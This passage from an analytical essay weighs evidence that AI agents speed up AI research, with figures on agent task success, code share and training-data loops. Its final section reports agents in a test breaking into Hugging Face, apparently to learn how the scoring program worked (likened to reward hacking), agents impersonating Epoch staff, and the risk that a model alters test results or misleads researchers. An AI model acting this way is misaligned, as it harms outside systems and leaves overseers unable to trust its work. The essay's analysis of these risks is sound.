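| No loop | 14 + 0 | 14 + 0 | 14 + 0 |
| Loop with r = 1.5, shrinking returns to other inputs | 12 + 2 | 11 + 3 | 9.5 + 4.5 |
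| Loop with r = 0.5, growing returns to other inputs | 8 + 6 | 11 + 3 | 12.5 + 1.5 |

In the second case, a compounding loop is already operating, and if it continued, the line would bend upwards within a few years. In the third, the loop has nearly finished. We could distinguish the cases only by measuring gains at constant inputs, but the index contains no information about compute.

A bootstrapping loop would produce models that get better results at lower cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra is one such model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a score 9 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost. But that is only the cost of running the finished model. OpenAI may have spent more compute and researcher time on the training that made it cheap to run.

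### Agents that do research

The more detailed figures on the research loop come from OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, though success depended heavily on the kind of work.

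| Work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for serving models | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign as the agents improved. The figures understate the improvement if researchers held back the hardest tasks in March and assign them now, but overstate it if researchers have learned to assign tasks that agents do well.

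The inputs to the research loop are also growing, because agents' use of compute has risen quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the median researcher using coding agents consumed just over $600 worth of output a day in mid-August and $2,400 by October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5.

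OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation, in separate questions, how much of their team's headcount and how much of its compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of compute. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, the first answer would mean that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). Most teams would probably lose less than 40% of their output if they lost 40% of their people, so the real figure may be lower. The answers are also only opinions about a hypothetical trade.

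People still supply most of the ideas. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In pretraining, some researchers said they had developed solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than four fifths of the code the company published in May 2026. *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?* gives the share before February 2025, when Claude Code came out, as "low single-digits". A large share of the code doesn't mean an equally large gain in speed. If agents make a fraction f of the work s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

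1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose that writing code takes 40% of a project's time and that Claude does four fifths of it instantly. This saves 32% of the total time, so the project goes only about 1.5 times as fast. The remaining tasks take up a growing share of the schedule. OpenAI expects work that is hard to automate, and possibly compute, to constrain progress in this way.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. The company says that it hasn't reached this point and that reaching it isn't inevitable. OpenAI's safety framework sets a lower bar for a "High" rating in AI self-improvement, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with that rating. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the tests behind the rating. In one, the model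 has to find out why a research experiment failed. In another, it has to cut the time it takes to train a small language model to a given accuracy. In a third, it has to improve an already trained model within a fixed budget of time and compute.

The third test comes closest to measuring a gain ratio, because it limits the compute. If OpenAI gave it to successive models, each of which had helped train the next, the results would show whether better models are better at improving models. But a small, well-defined training problem is easier than improving a frontier model, where nobody knows in advance which problem to work on.

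All this is consistent with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that each point on Epoch's index makes AI research about 9% more productive. Self-sustaining acceleration would require at least 15%. Two of the paper's coauthors call the calibration a very loose first draft in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI. The most uncertain and most important part is how much an increase in a model's capabilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. The coauthors list several reasons why an acceleration might stop, including shortages of data, compute and experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

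*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a September survey that hasn't been peer reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion about a wider range of systems, including ones that train on their own data. It finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next change, but that no study has yet established that improvement reliably accelerates.

### Who makes the training data?

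The research loop could feed the data loop if agents built the environments that later agents train in. That would ease the shortage of human expertise that Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs described. But at OpenAI, agents complete this kind of work on their own only 29% of the time.

A low success rate matters less when mistakes are easy to find, but a broken environment can look similar to a working one. Suppose a reviewer passes 95% of the sound environments and 10% of the faulty ones. Since 29% of the environments are sound, about 80% of those that pass would be sound. Each faulty environment that passed would do more damage than a single wrong answer in ReST-EM, because every attempt in it would receive a faulty score.

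Developers therefore still pay people for their most valuable data. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations for its "Project Mercury". Scale AI, which supplies labelled data, has moved from crowdsourced work towards credentialed experts who write demonstrations and build RL environments. The start-up Mechanize builds environments in which an agent has to reproduce real software written by people.

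If developers pay for more expert work every year, some of the index's 14 points come from that work, just as some come from extra compute. OpenAI's report lists data and human labour as inputs to research alongside coding agents but concentrates on the agents, so its figures can't show what share of the training data agents generated, or how much that share improved the models. The first of the five questions asked of each case, where the tasks came from, has only a partial answer for frontier models.

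### Would a shortage of data stop an acceleration?

Forethought concedes to the sceptics that shortages of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of data about coding but little about, for example, judging which experiments are worth running. Its main claim is about the period after AI systems match human researchers, when it expects data shortages to slow progress without preventing it from accelerating. It would be surprised if the shortages made the acceleration take more than twice as long.

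Its answer to a shortage of data is that better algorithms get the same capability from less of it, and that researchers can reuse one dataset in every experiment. It calls the harder problem the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, models will have only the inventor's few papers to learn from, which won't be enough if they learn as inefficiently as today's. AI systems might therefore become worse at AI research just after a breakthrough. To avoid this, developers would have to improve how models learn or have AI systems generate a large and varied set of examples.

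The data loop is well suited to the second remedy. Agents that use a new technique in thousands of experiments produce a record of how it works in practice, including the failed experiments, that no human text could supply. The paradigm tax is therefore a reason to expect trajectories to become more valuable as research advances.

Forethought's argument that such obstacles don't prevent acceleration depends on them slowing each advance by about the same factor. Suppose three successive advances would take 10, 8 and 6.4 months if that factor stayed constant. If it instead grows by 30% with each advance, they take 10, 10.4 and 10.8 months, and progress slows down.

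Whether the handicap stays constant seems to depend on the verifier. The handicap grew in R-Zero, where harder questions got less accurate answers, but Lean is as reliable for hard theorems as for easy ones. AI research lies somewhere between these cases. A training run is an objective test of whether a new method works, but some methods show a benefit only in large, expensive runs. Other research questions, such as which direction to pursue, may take years to answer.

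The sceptics' best evidence concerns how AI systems learn. Forethought expects these systems to discover much more efficient ways to learn, and treats people as proof that this is possible. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with repeated attempts at a task. Epoch concluded that they struggle to learn from experience. The result covers one game and predates the November models, but it bears directly on the ability that Forethought's argument depends on.

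Forethought acknowledges that compute is the other weak point. Some improvements to algorithms help only when developers also use more training compute. If algorithms improved half as fast with training compute held constant, the feedback would be half as strong. A feedback strength of 1.6 would fall to 0.8, and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought says this could very plausibly block the acceleration, but counts it as a shortage of compute, not of data. That distinction is correct, but a compute shortage would also limit the data loop, because agents need compute for every attempt.

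For work outside AI research, Forethought again relies on human data. It proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear cameras, which would give AI systems more than 300 years of experience of that job in four months. Firms may refuse because their data often sets them apart from competitors. Forethought suggests that AI companies could pay very high prices or give each firm exclusive use of the model trained on its data. Most of this seems feasible. But if general ability at work comes from recording people, the agents will have bootstrapped only a better method of learning, and the knowledge itself will have come from people.

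### Agents that reached outside systems

The bootstrapping argument favours open environments, where observations come from the real world instead of another model's predictions. In 2026 several groups of agents did more in the real world than their developers had intended.

The most serious case was in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An investigation that METR published in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The attack therefore closely resembles reward hacking.

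OpenAI paused some of its RL work afterwards while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring. Axios reported in August that the pause on RL for models meant for release lasted two weeks. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point on Epoch's index, far too little to notice.

The change in how researchers spend their time may last longer. OpenAI reports that documented working time spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, through new hires and transfers from other work, and that it grew faster after the July incident. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by AI companies.

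Such incidents continued elsewhere after the pause. In October, agents in an outside alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. In its incident report, Epoch describes three events, all involving Trajectory Labs, and says the agents reached no private data. Even specialists in building environments can evidently misjudge what an agent will do with internet access.

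Rare behaviour is hard to avoid in large training runs. One pass through DeepSeek-V3.2's 85,000 prompts, with 16 attempts at each, would produce 1.36 million attempts. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking an outside system, the chance of at least one attack would be about 74%. RL could then make the behaviour more common if the attack raised the agent's score and nobody removed the attempt from the training data.

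OpenAI's safety assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra also considers the less visible danger that a model helping to build its successor could alter test results, generate unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Each contribution might look like ordinary work and pass both automated checks and human review. In a data loop, the next model would then be trained on any flawed data that got through.

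Developers can reduce these risks by cutting agents off from the internet, watching them more closely and keeping scoring programs out of their reach. OpenAI has strengthened its monitoring and its containment of models in training and testing. But an agent confined to copies of websites learns only what the copies contain, as Kimi K2's agents did with simulated tools. Open environments require more supervision, and people will do much of it until other models can supervise reliably.
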